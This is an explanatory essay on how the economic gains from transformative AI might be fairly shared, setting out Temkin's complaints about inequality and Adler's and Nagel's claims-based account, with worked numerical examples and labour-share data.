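# Fair Sharing of the Gains from Transformative AI: Complaints About Inequality and Claims to Benefits

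## Two ways to object to how AI gains are shared

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy as deeply as farming or industry did. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy gave the term roughly that meaning in 2016, and economists now use it when they study how wages and wealth would change if machines took over much of human work. Many of them expect such AI to make the world as a whole richer. Who should get the gains is a separate question, partly for economics and partly for the theory of distributive justice, the branch of philosophy concerned with how much each person should have.

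A bookkeeper's pay might stay the same while the owners of a few AI companies become richer than anyone has ever been. If she says only that it is unfair for others to have so much more than she has, she has a *complaint*, which is an objection to one state of affairs that mentions no other. If she says that another arrangement, such as a tax on the companies' profits, would have left her better off, she has a *claim*, which is a ground for favouring one state of affairs over another. The word *objection* covers both.

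Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, finds both claims and complaints in everyday talk about fairness. People sometimes hold that only those affected by a decision should have a say in it, where being affected means that one would fare better under one option than another. This is the language of claims, which Adler develops from the work of the philosopher Thomas Nagel. At other times the worse-off object only that others have more, without naming a particular alternative. Larry Temkin built a theory of inequality on such complaints.

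A person can have a complaint about inequality without a claim to benefits, and vice versa. If no policy could have moved any of the owners' fortune to the bookkeeper, she may still have a complaint, but she has no claim to a share. If everyone is equally badly off and a better policy would have helped them all, they each have a claim to benefits but no complaint about inequality.

### Why AI income may go to a few

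Economists divide a country's income between labour, meaning pay and benefits, and capital, meaning income from owning things such as firms, buildings, machines, data centres and AI models. An employer who hands a task to AI pays the owners of the software and chips instead of a worker. If employers do this for many tasks at once, people receive more income as owners and less as workers.

Ownership varies between people far more than the capacity to work does. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue that this is because each person has one brain, whereas nothing limits how much capital a person can accumulate and leave to heirs. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. They cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and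 above 0.9 for holdings of public company stock. They expect AI to have even fewer owners, because training a leading model costs so much that a handful of companies dominate the market, and those companies can copy a finished model onto new hardware almost at once.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, estimate how far income could shift from labour to capital, using a model from the economics team of the AI company Anthropic. They treat the US economy as many tasks, each done by a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper, and project it to 2030 under three sets of assumptions. Labour's share of income starts at 60 percent and falls to 59.4 percent in the modest scenario, 56.1 in the substantial one and 45.2 in the extreme one, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. In the extreme scenario, output is 32 percent higher than it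 would have been without AI, but total labour income is about the same because workers get a smaller share of a larger total (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). Capital income is 81 percent higher, so nearly the whole gain goes to owners of capital.

Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to these scenarios. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one was already too mild to fit the data.

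Standard theory also supports the opposite outcome. In the usual long-run models, as Korinek and colleagues acknowledge, high returns lead investors to build more machines until the return falls back to normal, and the productivity gains end up in wages. Their scenarios favour capital partly because 2030 is too soon for that adjustment. Growiec and colleagues show that the optimistic argument depends on some essential tasks still requiring a person. As long as they do, human work stays scarce and labour keeps a substantial share of income, however good AI becomes at everything else. Once AI can do every essential task, labour's share in their model heads towards zero, and the share of physical capital, chiefly computing hardware and robots, heads towards one. Much of the disagreement over long-run concentration is therefore about whether any essential work will remain that only people can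 do.

Competition also affects who gains from AI. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in July that lower- and middle-income workers might benefit most (Barr, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026)). In a November speech, he contrasted a future in which AI becomes a cheap commodity and the gains are widely shared with one in which they go to the owners of a few winning companies, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Early evidence is mixed. The review *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites experiments in which less experienced workers improved most when they used AI, but also a study of US firms in which the gains from investing in AI went mainly to larger ones.

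Labour's share of US income was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, its lowest level, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. From the Second World War until early this century, it had stayed between about 60 and 65 percent. On a different measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

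AI did not cause most of that fall. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, places the decline before the AI boom and cites the view of Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, that recent productivity gains predate AI too. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, agrees that the fall began earlier but expects AI to speed it up even if machines replace no one, because data centres absorb investment that would otherwise go into factories and housing. Data centres employ very few people, so demand for labour drops and wages grow more slowly.

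Krugman also warns against treating owners and workers as two classes, each with a single interest. The extreme scenario supports his warning, since pay in cognitive occupations such as management and office work ends up 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations ends up 34 percent higher.

Proposals for spreading the gains fall into four families:

- The Windfall Clause is a promise that an AI company makes in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large.
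- Public stakes give citizens, directly or through a public fund, part-ownership of AI companies or of capital more widely.
- Dividends pay every citizen an equal part of some common revenue, for instance from the sale of permits to build computing capacity and robots.
- Taxes on capital, computing power or the use of AI can fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.

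### Distributions, transfers and what is possible

To assess either objection, we need to describe who ends up with what. A *distribution* specifies how well off each person in a population is. Adler's version also includes how prudently each person behaved, because he allows that someone who is badly off through her own recklessness may have a weaker objection, or none. A person's *well-being level* is how well her life goes for her overall.

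Well-being depends partly on money, but also on health, friendship and the purpose that some people find in their work. A thousand dollars also usually does more for a poor person than for a billionaire. Wages and profits are therefore only indirect evidence of how well-being is distributed. If a government paid a displaced worker her old salary, her income would not fall, but she might still be worse off because she had lost work that gave her purpose.

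The *Pareto principle*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, holds that one distribution is better than another if everyone is better off in it. In a strong version, it is enough that some people are better off and nobody is worse off. Either version can be applied by comparing how each person fares in the two distributions, without judging whether one person's life is going better than someone else's.

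The second basic idea does require such judgments. A *Pigou-Dalton transfer*, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, moves well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one. The worse-off person gains exactly what the better-off person loses, the two do not swap ranks, and no one else is affected. If the better-off person starts at level *h* and the worse-off person at level *l*, with *h* > *l*, a transfer of size Δ > 0 takes them to *h* − Δ and *l* + Δ. It counts as a Pigou-Dalton transfer only if *h* − Δ ≥ *l* + Δ. With starting levels of 12 and 6, a transfer of 2 qualifies because it leaves them at 10 and 8, but a transfer of 4 does not because it leaves them at 8 and 10.

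The transfer is a way to describe how two distributions differ, since nobody can literally hand over well-being. The condition about leaks also concerns well-being, not cash. A tax that wastes some money on administration might lose no well-being if each dollar does more good for the recipient than for the taxpayer. Economists who study income inequality typically assume that such a transfer of income reduces inequality. Adler also argues that a Pigou-Dalton transfer of well-being between people who have been equally and sufficiently prudent makes a distribution more just.

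Some philosophers would compare people's *resources*, the means at their disposal, rather than their well-being. John Rawls proposed *primary goods*, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which people have reason to want whatever their plans. Others compare *capabilities*, what a person is really able to do and be. Adler assumes well-being, adjusted for responsibility, as the measure without trying to settle that debate, but he points out that a rule favouring Pigou-Dalton transfers of something other than well-being can conflict with the Pareto principle. Because people want different things, a rule that evens out what they hold may favour a distribution that leaves everyone worse off.

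The *feasible set* contains the distributions that people could in fact bring about. It is smaller than the set that the arithmetic of national income allows. Korinek and colleagues calculate that, in the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9 percent of US output would keep cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent ahead. They add that no society has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology. If AI displaced many workers but added less to output, the same compensation would use up 84 percent of the gain.

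What is feasible also depends on who acts. Growiec and colleagues stress that capital moves across borders much more easily than labour, so a tax that many countries could sustain together may fail if one country imposes it alone.

### A running example

A hypothetical society has three equally large groups. Owners hold the AI companies and the computing power, Workers live on their wages, and the Poor have little wealth or income. The table gives the well-being of each person in each group under five distributions.

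| Distribution | Owners | Workers | Poor | What happens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| No AI | 20 | 15 | 10 | The society never develops transformative AI |
| Equal without AI | 15 | 15 | 15 | There is no transformative AI, and everyone is equally well off |
| Unshared AI | 100 | 15 | 10 | AI arrives and the Owners keep the whole gain |
| Shared AI | 85 | 22 | 18 | The Owners give up part of the gain to the other groups |
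| Heavily shared AI | 40 | 30 | 25 | The Owners give up far more, and sharing shrinks the total |

The numbers are invented, not forecasts. They measure well-being rather than dollars, and equal steps on the scale are equal gains. The same people exist in all five distributions, and nobody is worse off than anyone else through her own fault. The total might shrink under heavy sharing because the Owners invest less or move their capital abroad, but how much it would shrink under a real policy is an empirical question. The example also leaves open which of the five distributions are in the feasible set, since that depends on what governments, companies and voters can do and when they act.

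## Complaints about inequality within one distribution

Larry Temkin developed his theory of complaints in the book *Inequality* (1993), which begins by asking when one situation is worse than another regarding inequality. He believes it is bad for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. In his essay *Inequality* (2001), a summary of the book, he imagines giving one piece of candy to one girl and two to another. The girl with one piece will immediately call this unfair, and Temkin takes her reaction to show how closely equality and fairness are connected.

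He calls this concern *comparative fairness*. It is about how people fare relative to one another, so it differs from concern about how badly the worst-off live and from worry about the effects of inequality. Someone who fears that the owners of AI companies will buy elections has a reason to want less inequality, but if the owners stayed out of politics, that reason would disappear and a complaint of comparative unfairness would remain. Temkin says in his talk *Illuminating Egalitarianism* (2014) that inequality is bad "when, and because, it is unfair", so he has no objection to inequalities that people deserve.

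Hausman (2014), a philosopher, doubts that this explains much. Suppose two people have a pleasant day hiking, and the happier one also happens to see an eagle. On Temkin's view, it would have been better if the less happy hiker had seen it. Hausman asks why, and points out that "because it is comparatively unfair" is no answer if it only means "because it is unequal". Temkin does distinguish the two, since he holds that a deserved inequality is not unfair. But this distinction only identifies which inequalities are bad, and Hausman wants to know what makes them bad.

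Temkin relies largely on examples to make the idea persuasive. In one from *Egalitarianism Defended* (Temkin 2003), two sisters have wonderful lives, but Andrea's is slightly better than Becky's in every way that matters. Andrea finds a $20 bill on each weekly walk, while Becky never finds anything. Neither deserves her luck, and Becky feels no envy. If Temkin saw a bill on the path, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed, so that Becky could find it. Compassion cannot be the reason, because Becky's life is excellent.

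Another possible reason is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. Temkin separates this from comparative fairness by keeping the sisters' lives fixed and varying everyone else's. The sisters might be the two best-off people in the world or the two worst-off, or Andrea might be the best-off and Becky the worst-off. A prioritarian would care equally about Becky finding the money in all three cases, since her own life doesn't change. Temkin thinks it matters more when other people are better off than she is. A reader who sees no difference between the cases has little reason to accept complaints as a separate kind of objection.

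### Who has a complaint, and against what

Adler treats a complaint as a relation between one person and one distribution, because it involves no second distribution. We can still compare the strength of a person's complaints in two distributions, but the strength of each depends only on the distribution in which it arises.

A person can have a complaint without voicing it or even feeling it. *Complaints and inequality* (Cowell and Ebert, 2004) quotes an early article in which Temkin explains that the worst-off have a complaint even if they never complain. The best-off may be deeply troubled by inequality, but they have no complaint because nobody is doing better than they are. Complaints also belong to individuals, not groups. Temkin would favour a transfer from a better-off member of a disadvantaged group to a worse-off member of an advantaged one. A pensioner who owns a few AI shares may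 therefore have a stronger complaint than a well-paid engineer who owns none.

To measure a complaint, we need to know what level to compare the person with. Temkin considers three main answers:

- **The average.** Everyone below the average level of well-being has a complaint, equal to her distance from it.
- **The best-off person.** Everyone except the best-off has a complaint, equal to her distance from the top.
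- **Everyone better off.** Each person has a separate complaint against every person who is better off than she is, equal to the gap between them.

A person's complaint can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured against the average or against the best-off. In the Unshared AI distribution, where Owners are at 100, Workers at 15 and the Poor at 10, the average is about 41.7. A Worker is 26.7 below the average and 85 below the Owners. Suppose a few surgeons in this society are at 45, too few to change the average noticeably. They have no complaint against the average, but each has a complaint of 55 against the best-off.

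The average is the level everyone would have if people divided the same total equally, so it is a natural standard for someone who thinks of inequality as getting less than an equal share. When complaints are measured against the average, a person can acquire one without losing anything. In the No AI distribution, a Worker at 15 is at the average and has no complaint. In Unshared AI she is still at 15, but she has a complaint because the Owners' gains have raised the average.

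### Combining the complaints

To judge a whole distribution, we have to combine many people's complaints. The simplest method is to add them up. A second is to use a weighted sum that gives larger complaints disproportionate weight, for instance by squaring each one before adding. A third is to look only at the largest complaint. Adler also mentions a refinement of this third method, called leximin, which compares the second-largest complaints if the largest are equal, then the third-largest if those are equal too, and so on.

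Each method reflects a different idea about what makes inequality bad. Adding up the complaints fits Temkin's view that if it is bad for one person to be worse off than others through no fault of her own, it is worse for two people to be. Looking at the largest complaint fits our reaction to a bully who picks out a few victims while everyone else lives normally. A weighted sum is a compromise, since every complaint counts but one very large complaint can outweigh several small ones.

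The next table gives the simple sums for the five distributions in the running example, taking one person from each group.

| Distribution | Against the average | Against the best-off | Against everyone better off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal without AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No AI | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Heavily shared AI | 8.3 | 25 | 30 |
| Shared AI | 43.3 | 130 | 134 |
| Unshared AI | 58.3 | 175 | 180 |

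In Unshared AI, for example, the Worker is 85 below the Owner and the Poor person is 90 below, so their complaints total 175. If we count complaints against everyone better off, the Poor person also has a complaint of 5 against the Worker, which raises the total to 180.

All three measures put the distributions in the same order, as do squaring the complaints against the best-off and taking only the largest of them (0, 10, 15, 67 and 90). The first two columns have to agree here because nobody except the Owners is above the average. In that case, the total against the average is a fixed fraction of the total against the best-off, one third in this example.

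Equal without AI has the lowest total even though everyone in it is worse off than in Heavily shared AI. The levelling-down objection to equality starts from cases like this. Temkin accepts the ranking as a judgment about inequality alone. He holds that any reasonable egalitarian also cares about other things, including how well people's lives go, and may prefer the less equal distribution overall.

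Part of the table's order is less secure than it looks, because it measures the strength of a complaint as the simple difference between two levels. Temkin argues that the same difference matters more when people are badly off. A person at 1,000 is only half as well off as someone at 2,000, while the same gap leaves a person at 1,000,000 99.9 percent as well off as someone at 1,001,000.

Suppose instead that we measure each shortfall as a fraction of the best-off person's level, and that zero on the scale is a meaningful starting point. In No AI, the Workers fall short by a quarter and the Poor by a half, for a total of 0.75. In Heavily shared AI, the Workers again fall short by a quarter but the Poor by only three eighths, for a total of 0.625. People now have less to complain about in Heavily shared AI than in No AI, which reverses the earlier ranking.

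Temkin thinks purely proportional measures go too far, because they treat a shortfall of 9 at level 1 as equal to a shortfall of 900 at level 100. His own view lies between differences and proportions, but according to Adler he gives no formula for it. The theory therefore does not determine which of these two distributions is worse. Unshared AI is far worse than both on either measure.

### Why complaints can conflict with Pigou-Dalton transfers

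The three measures come apart in a small example from Adler. Three people are at 10, 20 and 100. A transfer of 5 from the second person to the first leaves them at 15, 15 and 100. This is a Pigou-Dalton transfer, so Adler holds that the new distribution is more just. The complaints change as follows:

| Measure | Before: (10, 20, 100) | After: (15, 15, 100) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sum against the average | 33.3 + 23.3 = 56.7 | 28.3 + 28.3 = 56.7 |
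| Sum against the best-off | 90 + 80 = 170 | 85 + 85 = 170 |
| Sum against everyone better off | 90 + 10 + 80 = 180 | 85 + 85 = 170 |

When we compare each person with the average or the best-off, one person's complaint shrinks by 5 and the other's grows by 5, so the total stays the same. When we compare each person with everyone who is better off than them, the total falls because the poorest person no longer has a complaint of 10 against the second.

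This last result holds for every Pigou-Dalton transfer. When each person's complaint is measured against everyone better off, the complaints add up to the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people. A transfer of size Δ narrows the gap between the giver and the receiver by 2Δ. For anyone better off than both or worse off than both, one gap grows by Δ and the other shrinks by Δ, so the changes cancel. For anyone in between, the combined gap to the two does not grow. The total therefore falls by at least 2Δ, which is 10 in Adler's example. Applied to incomes, this measure corresponds to the absolute Gini, a version of the Gini coefficient that depends on the size of income gaps rather than their ratio to average income.

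Temkin nevertheless writes that the Pigou-Dalton principle needs "serious modification", because a transfer between two people also changes the gaps between each of them and everyone else. Whether inequality falls overall depends on how many of those gaps grow or shrink, and by how much. Suppose a fourth person in Adler's example is at 5. Before the transfer, she is 5 below one person and 15 below another. Afterwards, she is 10 below both. Her smaller complaint has doubled and her larger one has shrunk by a third. Temkin thinks we cannot assume that such changes balance out.

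The history of the principle gives his doubt some support. Cowell and Ebert note that Pigou discussed only a society of two people, where a transfer changes no other gap, and that Dalton extended the idea to larger populations. Cowell and Ebert also cite experiments suggesting that people's judgments may violate Dalton's version but fit Pigou's.

How serious the conflict is depends on how we combine complaints. Adler works through the possibilities:

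- Complaints against the average violate the principle whichever way we combine them, because a transfer between two people who both stay above the average changes nobody's complaint.
- Looking only at the largest complaint violates it whichever level we compare people with, because a transfer between two people in the middle does nothing for the person at the bottom.
- Complaints against the best-off violate it if we simply add them, but satisfy it if larger complaints get extra weight. In the example, the sum of the squares falls from 14,500 to 14,450.
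- Complaints against everyone better off satisfy it with either a simple or a weighted sum.

In every violation on this list, a transfer that the principle counts as an improvement leaves the total or the largest complaint unchanged. None of these methods makes a Pigou-Dalton transfer look harmful. That would happen only if the strength of a complaint grew more slowly than the gap behind it, which is the opposite of giving large complaints extra weight. Adler wants to defend the principle and counts the conflict against the complaint theory. Someone who likes both the principle and the theory could instead choose a measure that satisfies the principle.

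Cowell and Ebert show exactly how much weighting this takes when the comparison is with the best-off. From a short list of conditions on how an inequality measure should behave, they derive a family of measures for incomes:

*T* = [ Σ *w*ₖ (*x*ₙ − *x*ₖ)^ε ]^(1/ε)

Here *x*ₙ is the highest income, *x*ₖ is another person's income, and the weights *w*ₖ are positive and sum to 1. The number ε, which cannot be zero in this formula, sets how much extra influence large complaints have. If there is a single richest person, a transfer from her to anyone else always reduces *T*. A transfer from a richer to a poorer person among everyone else reduces *T* only if ε is greater than 1 and the weights never rise with income, or if ε equals 1 and the weights strictly fall as income rises. With equal weights and ε = 1, *T* would therefore not change if a government taxed the middle class to help the poor.

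### When a few people are extremely rich

Temkin considers how inequality changes as people move from a better-off group to a worse-off one while the gap between the groups stays the same. At first only a few people are worse off, then half are, and finally almost everyone is. An economy in which a handful of people own the AI would resemble the last stage.

He finds reasons for three verdicts. Inequality might get steadily worse, because more and more people fall behind. When he asks audiences to name the worst periods of inequality in history, one of the most common answers is medieval Europe, which they picture as a few nobles living in luxury among masses of peasants. Inequality might get worse and then better, because at both ends of the sequence almost everyone is equal and only a few people are better or worse off than the rest. Or it might get steadily better, because nobody at the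 last stage has been singled out for bad treatment, and dividing up the wealth of a few would give each of the others very little.

Which of these verdicts we reach depends largely on the measure we choose. In a hypothetical society of 100 people, the better-off are at 100 and the worse-off are at 10.

| Measure | 1 person worse off | 50 worse off | 99 worse off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sum against the best-off | 90 | 4,500 | 8,910 |
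| Sum against the average | 89.1 | 2,250 | 89.1 |
| Sum against everyone better off | 8,910 | 225,000 | 8,910 |
| Largest complaint against the average | 89.1 | 45 | 0.9 |

Only the comparison with the best-off matches the reaction to medieval Europe. On the other measures, a society with one magnate and 99 poor people is less objectionable than one that is half rich and half poor.

The table keeps the gap fixed, but AI might concentrate a given fortune in fewer hands. Suppose that 50 owners are each 180 above the other 50 people, and that one owner then takes the entire surplus and ends up 9,000 above everyone else. Concentration now makes inequality worse by all three sums, but by very different amounts. The sum against the best-off rises about a hundredfold, from 9,000 to 891,000. The other two roughly double, from 4,500 to 8,910 against the average and from 450,000 to 891,000 against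 everyone better off.

These figures represent well-being, not money, and very rich people can differ greatly in wealth without differing in well-being. Temkin gives the example of an actor who earns $1 million per film and an actress who earns $20 million. Since both have far more than they need, we can reasonably assume that they are equally well off. If the same is true of a billionaire and a trillionaire, the rest of the population has no stronger complaint against the trillionaire than against the billionaire.

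Comparing everyone with the best-off also makes the result depend heavily on one person. Cowell and Ebert warn that some of their measures are oversensitive to small changes in the top income, and that in practice we may not know who the richest person is or what she earns. They suggest dividing the population into equal-sized groups by income and using a representative income for the top group. When ε is zero or negative, inequality on their family of measures drops to zero if the second-richest person catches up with the richest, however poor everyone else is. They regard this as defensible only for someone whose main concern is that a single person stands out. Such measures would be ill-suited to judging an economy in which two AI magnates were equally rich and everyone else had far less.

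The average depends less on any one person, but comparing people with it is a poor way to measure inequality among the rich. Temkin discusses a case in which the philosopher Roger Crisp asks whether fine wine should go to 10 Rich people at level 80 or 10,000 Super-rich people at level 90, when each recipient would gain 2. Crisp thinks that the Rich have no special priority. Temkin disagrees, but he notes that an egalitarian who compares people with the average could accept Crisp's view, because a gain of 2 to any one person above the average raises the average by the same amount. Similarly, this measure would change by the same amount whether an extra unit of well-being from AI went to a founder or to a moderately wealthy investor. The sum of complaints against the best-off person would rise if the unit went to a founder who was already at the top, and fall slightly if it went to the investor.

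Comparing people with everyone better off avoids this problem and satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle. But, like comparing them with the average, it has a consequence that Temkin calls "surprising and somewhat dismaying". Suppose an AI company gave large stakes to 49 of the 99 poor people in the table and lifted them to the magnate's level. Nobody would be worse off than before, but the sum of complaints against everyone better off would rise from 8,910 to 225,000, because each of the 50 remaining poor people would have a complaint against each of the 50 rich people. The sum of complaints against the best-off would fall from 8,910 to 4,500. The philosopher Mosquera argues for a related egalitarian objection to policies that reduce the number of deprived people without ending deprivation.

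Temkin thinks supporters of programmes that help only some of the poor may have to defend them on grounds other than equality, such as the good they do for the people they reach, but he does not conclude that we should oppose the programmes. A transfer from the richest that reaches all the worse-off avoids this difficulty, and he suspects that it would cost the rich relatively little. He cites a 1998 United Nations estimate that less than 4 percent of the wealth of the world's 225 richest people would cover the extra cost of basic education, health care, food, water and sanitation for everyone.

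## Claims to be better off in one distribution than in another

A person's claim comes from what a decision would do for her, unlike a complaint, which comes from the gap between her and the people above her. Moving the hypothetical society from Unshared AI to Shared AI would raise a Poor person from 10 to 18 and lower an Owner from 100 to 85. The Poor person therefore has a claim to Shared AI and the Owner has a claim to Unshared AI, so we need some way to judge which claim is stronger.

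In *The Justification of Equality*, a 1977 lecture, Nagel proposes that a person's claim is more urgent the worse off she is. He compares three ways of treating people as equals. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, give each person something like a vote, weighted by how much she has at stake. Defenders of individual rights give each person a limited veto over what others may do to her. Egalitarians give preference to people's most urgent needs. Nagel thinks a plausible morality will show the influence of all three, so urgency is one consideration among several.

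Nagel's main example is a parent with two children, one healthy and happy and the other with a painful handicap. The family can move to an expensive city, where the second child would get special treatment and schooling, or to a pleasant suburb, where the first child would flourish. Nagel stipulates that the first child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the second would from the city, and that the parent cannot compensate the child who loses out. He still thinks it is more urgent to help the second child, although other considerations may outweigh this. He believes helping the second child would be just as urgent if the family had a third child who was also healthy and happy.

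Nagel traces this to how concern for others arises. We put ourselves in other people's places one person at a time, so we have a separate concern for each person rather than mixing everyone's interests together in what he calls "a big hopper."

Urgency cannot simply be the strength of a person's desire. Nagel quotes an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon of a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. His claim to help with the monument is weaker than a claim to help getting enough to eat. In a *Panel Discussion* from 1979, Nagel suggested that urgent needs, such as medical care and education, are those a person must meet to pursue any aims at all.

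### Direction and strength

Adler turns Nagel's idea into a more exact theory. Given two distributions, a person has a claim in favor of the one in which she is better off, and this is the claim's *direction*. If she is equally well off in both, she has no claim either way. A claim's *strength* determines how much it counts against other people's claims.

The table shows the direction of each person's claim in four choices, and how much well-being she has at stake.

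| Choice | Owner | Worker | Poor person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI or Unshared AI | Unshared, by 80 | No claim | No claim |
| Equal without AI or Unshared AI | Unshared, by 85 | No claim | Equal, by 5 |
| Unshared AI or Shared AI | Unshared, by 15 | Shared, by 7 | Shared, by 8 |
| Shared AI or Heavily shared AI | Shared, by 45 | Heavily shared, by 8 | Heavily shared, by 7 |

In the first row, the Worker has no claim because she is at 15 with or without AI, even though the Owners' gains give her a complaint against the average.

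In the third row, the Owner has a claim to keep what he has. Well-off people can have claims too, so anyone who defends a tax on AI fortunes has to answer the claims of the people who would pay it.

### Deriving the Pareto principle

Suppose everyone is better off in one distribution than in another. If being better off gives each person a claim, then every claim favors the first distribution. If only claims count in judging which distribution is more just, then the first is more just, as the Pareto principle implies.

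The strong version follows in the same way. If some people are better off in one distribution than in another and nobody is worse off, there is at least one claim for that distribution and none against it. So Unshared AI is more just than No AI, even though the Owners take the whole gain. Many egalitarians will find this hard to accept, and complaints about inequality do count against it.

They would dispute the second premise. Adler (2016) defends it in *Justice, Claims and Prioritarianism* by tying distributive justice to the separateness of persons, the idea that each person has her own life and her own point of view. If a distribution is at least as good from everyone's point of view and better from someone's, only an impersonal consideration could count against it. Adler allows that morality may include such considerations but does not regard them as part of justice, so he leaves open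 whether a distribution that is better for everyone could be worse all things considered.

### Deriving the Pigou-Dalton principle

When claims conflict, we need a further premise about their strength. Starting from Unshared AI, suppose a transfer moves 8 units of well-being from an Owner to a Poor person. The Owner falls from 100 to 92 and the Poor person rises from 10 to 18. Adler's argument then runs as follows:

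1. The Owner is better off without the transfer, so he has a claim against it.
2. The Poor person is better off with the transfer, so she has a claim for it.
3. The Worker is at 15 either way, so she has no claim.
4. The Owner and the Poor person each have 8 units at stake, so neither has a stronger claim because of its size.
5. They have been equally prudent, so neither has a weaker claim because of recklessness.
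6. The Poor person is worse off than the Owner both before and after the transfer. If nothing else separates two claims, the worse-off person's claim is stronger.
7. The Poor person therefore has the stronger claim, and the transfer makes the distribution more just.

A second transfer, of 7 units from the Owner to the Worker, results in Shared AI. Since each step is an improvement, Shared AI is more just than Unshared AI.

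These two principles settle which distribution is more just in seven of the ten possible pairs of the five distributions. No AI is less just than each of the other four. Shared AI and Heavily shared AI are both more just than Equal without AI, since everyone is better off in them, and Shared AI is more just than Unshared AI. The principles do not settle whether Equal without AI is more just than Unshared AI, or whether Heavily shared AI is more just than either Unshared or Shared AI. In each of these three pairs, the Owners would lose more in total than the others would gain.

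### Does being worse off make a claim stronger?

The Pigou-Dalton argument depends almost entirely on its sixth step. Adler supports this step by imagining what the two people could say to each other. The worse-off person can point out that the level the other wants to keep is higher than the level she wants to reach. The better-off person has no reply, because he cannot say that he has more at stake or that she is less deserving.

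In *Matthew D. Adler*, a review of Adler's *Well-Being and Fair Distribution*, Voorhoeve gives an example from the book. One option leaves Arthur at 8 and Bob at 3, and the other leaves Arthur at 9 and Bob at 2. Each has one unit at stake, and Adler thinks Bob's claim is clearly stronger. This judgment is more modest than Nagel's judgment about the two children, which is that the worse-off child's claim is more urgent even though he would gain less.

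A utilitarian would say the two claims are equally strong, because both options contain 11 units. She might add that we favour Bob because we are used to thinking about money, and that we may feel less sure his claim is stronger once we remember that the units measure well-being.

The utilitarian can appeal to the economist John Harsanyi's version of the veil of ignorance, in which you choose between Unshared AI and Shared AI without knowing who you will be, but with an equal chance of landing in each group. Your expected well-being is about 41.7 in both cases, so if you care only about that, you will be indifferent between them. Rawls avoids this result by giving people behind his veil no probabilities, which he thinks would lead them to protect the worst-off.

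Adler thinks equal chances model ignorance at least as well, and he accepts that a rational person may be neutral about risks to her own well-being. He concludes that the veil does not reliably support even the judgment that an equal distribution is more just than an unequal one with the same total. He takes this as a reason to reject the veil, but a committed utilitarian could reject the judgment instead.

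Soto (2024), in *Three Kinds of Prioritarianism*, raises a different problem. Nagel hopes to justify priority for the worse-off by seeking the outcome that comes closest to being acceptable to everyone. But to decide how unacceptable an outcome is to someone, we must already know how much it matters that she is badly off. Soto therefore argues that the priority comes from the standard of urgency, which the appeal to unanimity presupposes. Adler's derivation avoids this problem because he openly takes the stronger claim of the worse-off as a premise. But it therefore gives a utilitarian who rejects that premise no independent ground for accepting it.

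The premise may also fail at some levels of well-being. In the 1979 panel, Nagel said that equality matters only when some people are seriously deprived. He saw no problem of equality in a choice between incomes ranging from $50,000 to $500,000 and an income of $100,000 for everyone. These were very high incomes in 1979. *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (Crisp 2003) goes further and argues that we should replace priority for the worse-off with a principle of sufficiency, based on compassion for people who are badly off.

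This matters for AI because a very productive economy might lift everyone out of serious deprivation. If the threshold for having enough in the running example is 18, the Poor have enough in Shared AI, and Nagel's remark gives no reason to move to Heavily shared AI. If the threshold is 25, the Workers and the Poor still have urgent claims. Adler's premise, by contrast, applies at every level, so a person at 1,000 has a stronger claim to a unit of well-being than a person at 2,000.

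### From the two principles to prioritarianism

To rank the three remaining pairs, we need to compare losses and gains of different sizes. Prioritarians do this with a formula, which Adler derives by adding further conditions.

*Anonymity* means that it makes no difference who is in which position. If two people swap levels and nobody else is affected, their claims are equally strong and the two distributions are equally just. Any reshuffling of the same levels is a series of such swaps, so the resulting distribution is equally just too.

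*Separability* means that how we rank the options doesn't depend on the levels of people the choice leaves unaffected. Adler shows that the Pigou-Dalton principle does not guarantee this. Suppose we rank distributions in a three-person society by adding 3 times the lowest level, 2 times the middle level and 1 times the highest. This rule always favours Pigou-Dalton transfers. But whether it favours a policy that raises Ken from 50 to 60 and lowers Larry from 200 to 175 can depend on the level of Jim, whom the policy does not affect. If Jim is at 20, Ken's gain counts double, and the total changes by 20 − 25 = −5, so the policy makes things worse. If Jim is at 100, Ken is the worst-off and his gain counts triple, so the total changes by 30 − 25 = +5 and the policy makes things better.

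Someone who cares about how people fare relative to one another may welcome this result. Adler admits that his case for separability is weaker than his case for the Pareto and Pigou-Dalton principles. Part of his case is practical. Without separability, we would need to know how well off unaffected people are in other regions and generations before we could assess a local policy.

*Continuity* means that if one distribution is more just than another, a small enough change to it will not reverse the ranking. This excludes absolute priority for the worst-off, where we always side with the worst-off person and look at the next person up only to break ties. We would then rank Unshared AI above No AI, because the Poor are at 10 and the Workers at 15 in both, and the Owners are better off in Unshared AI. But if the Poor were at 9.999 in Unshared AI, we would have to rank No AI higher, however much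 the Owners gained.

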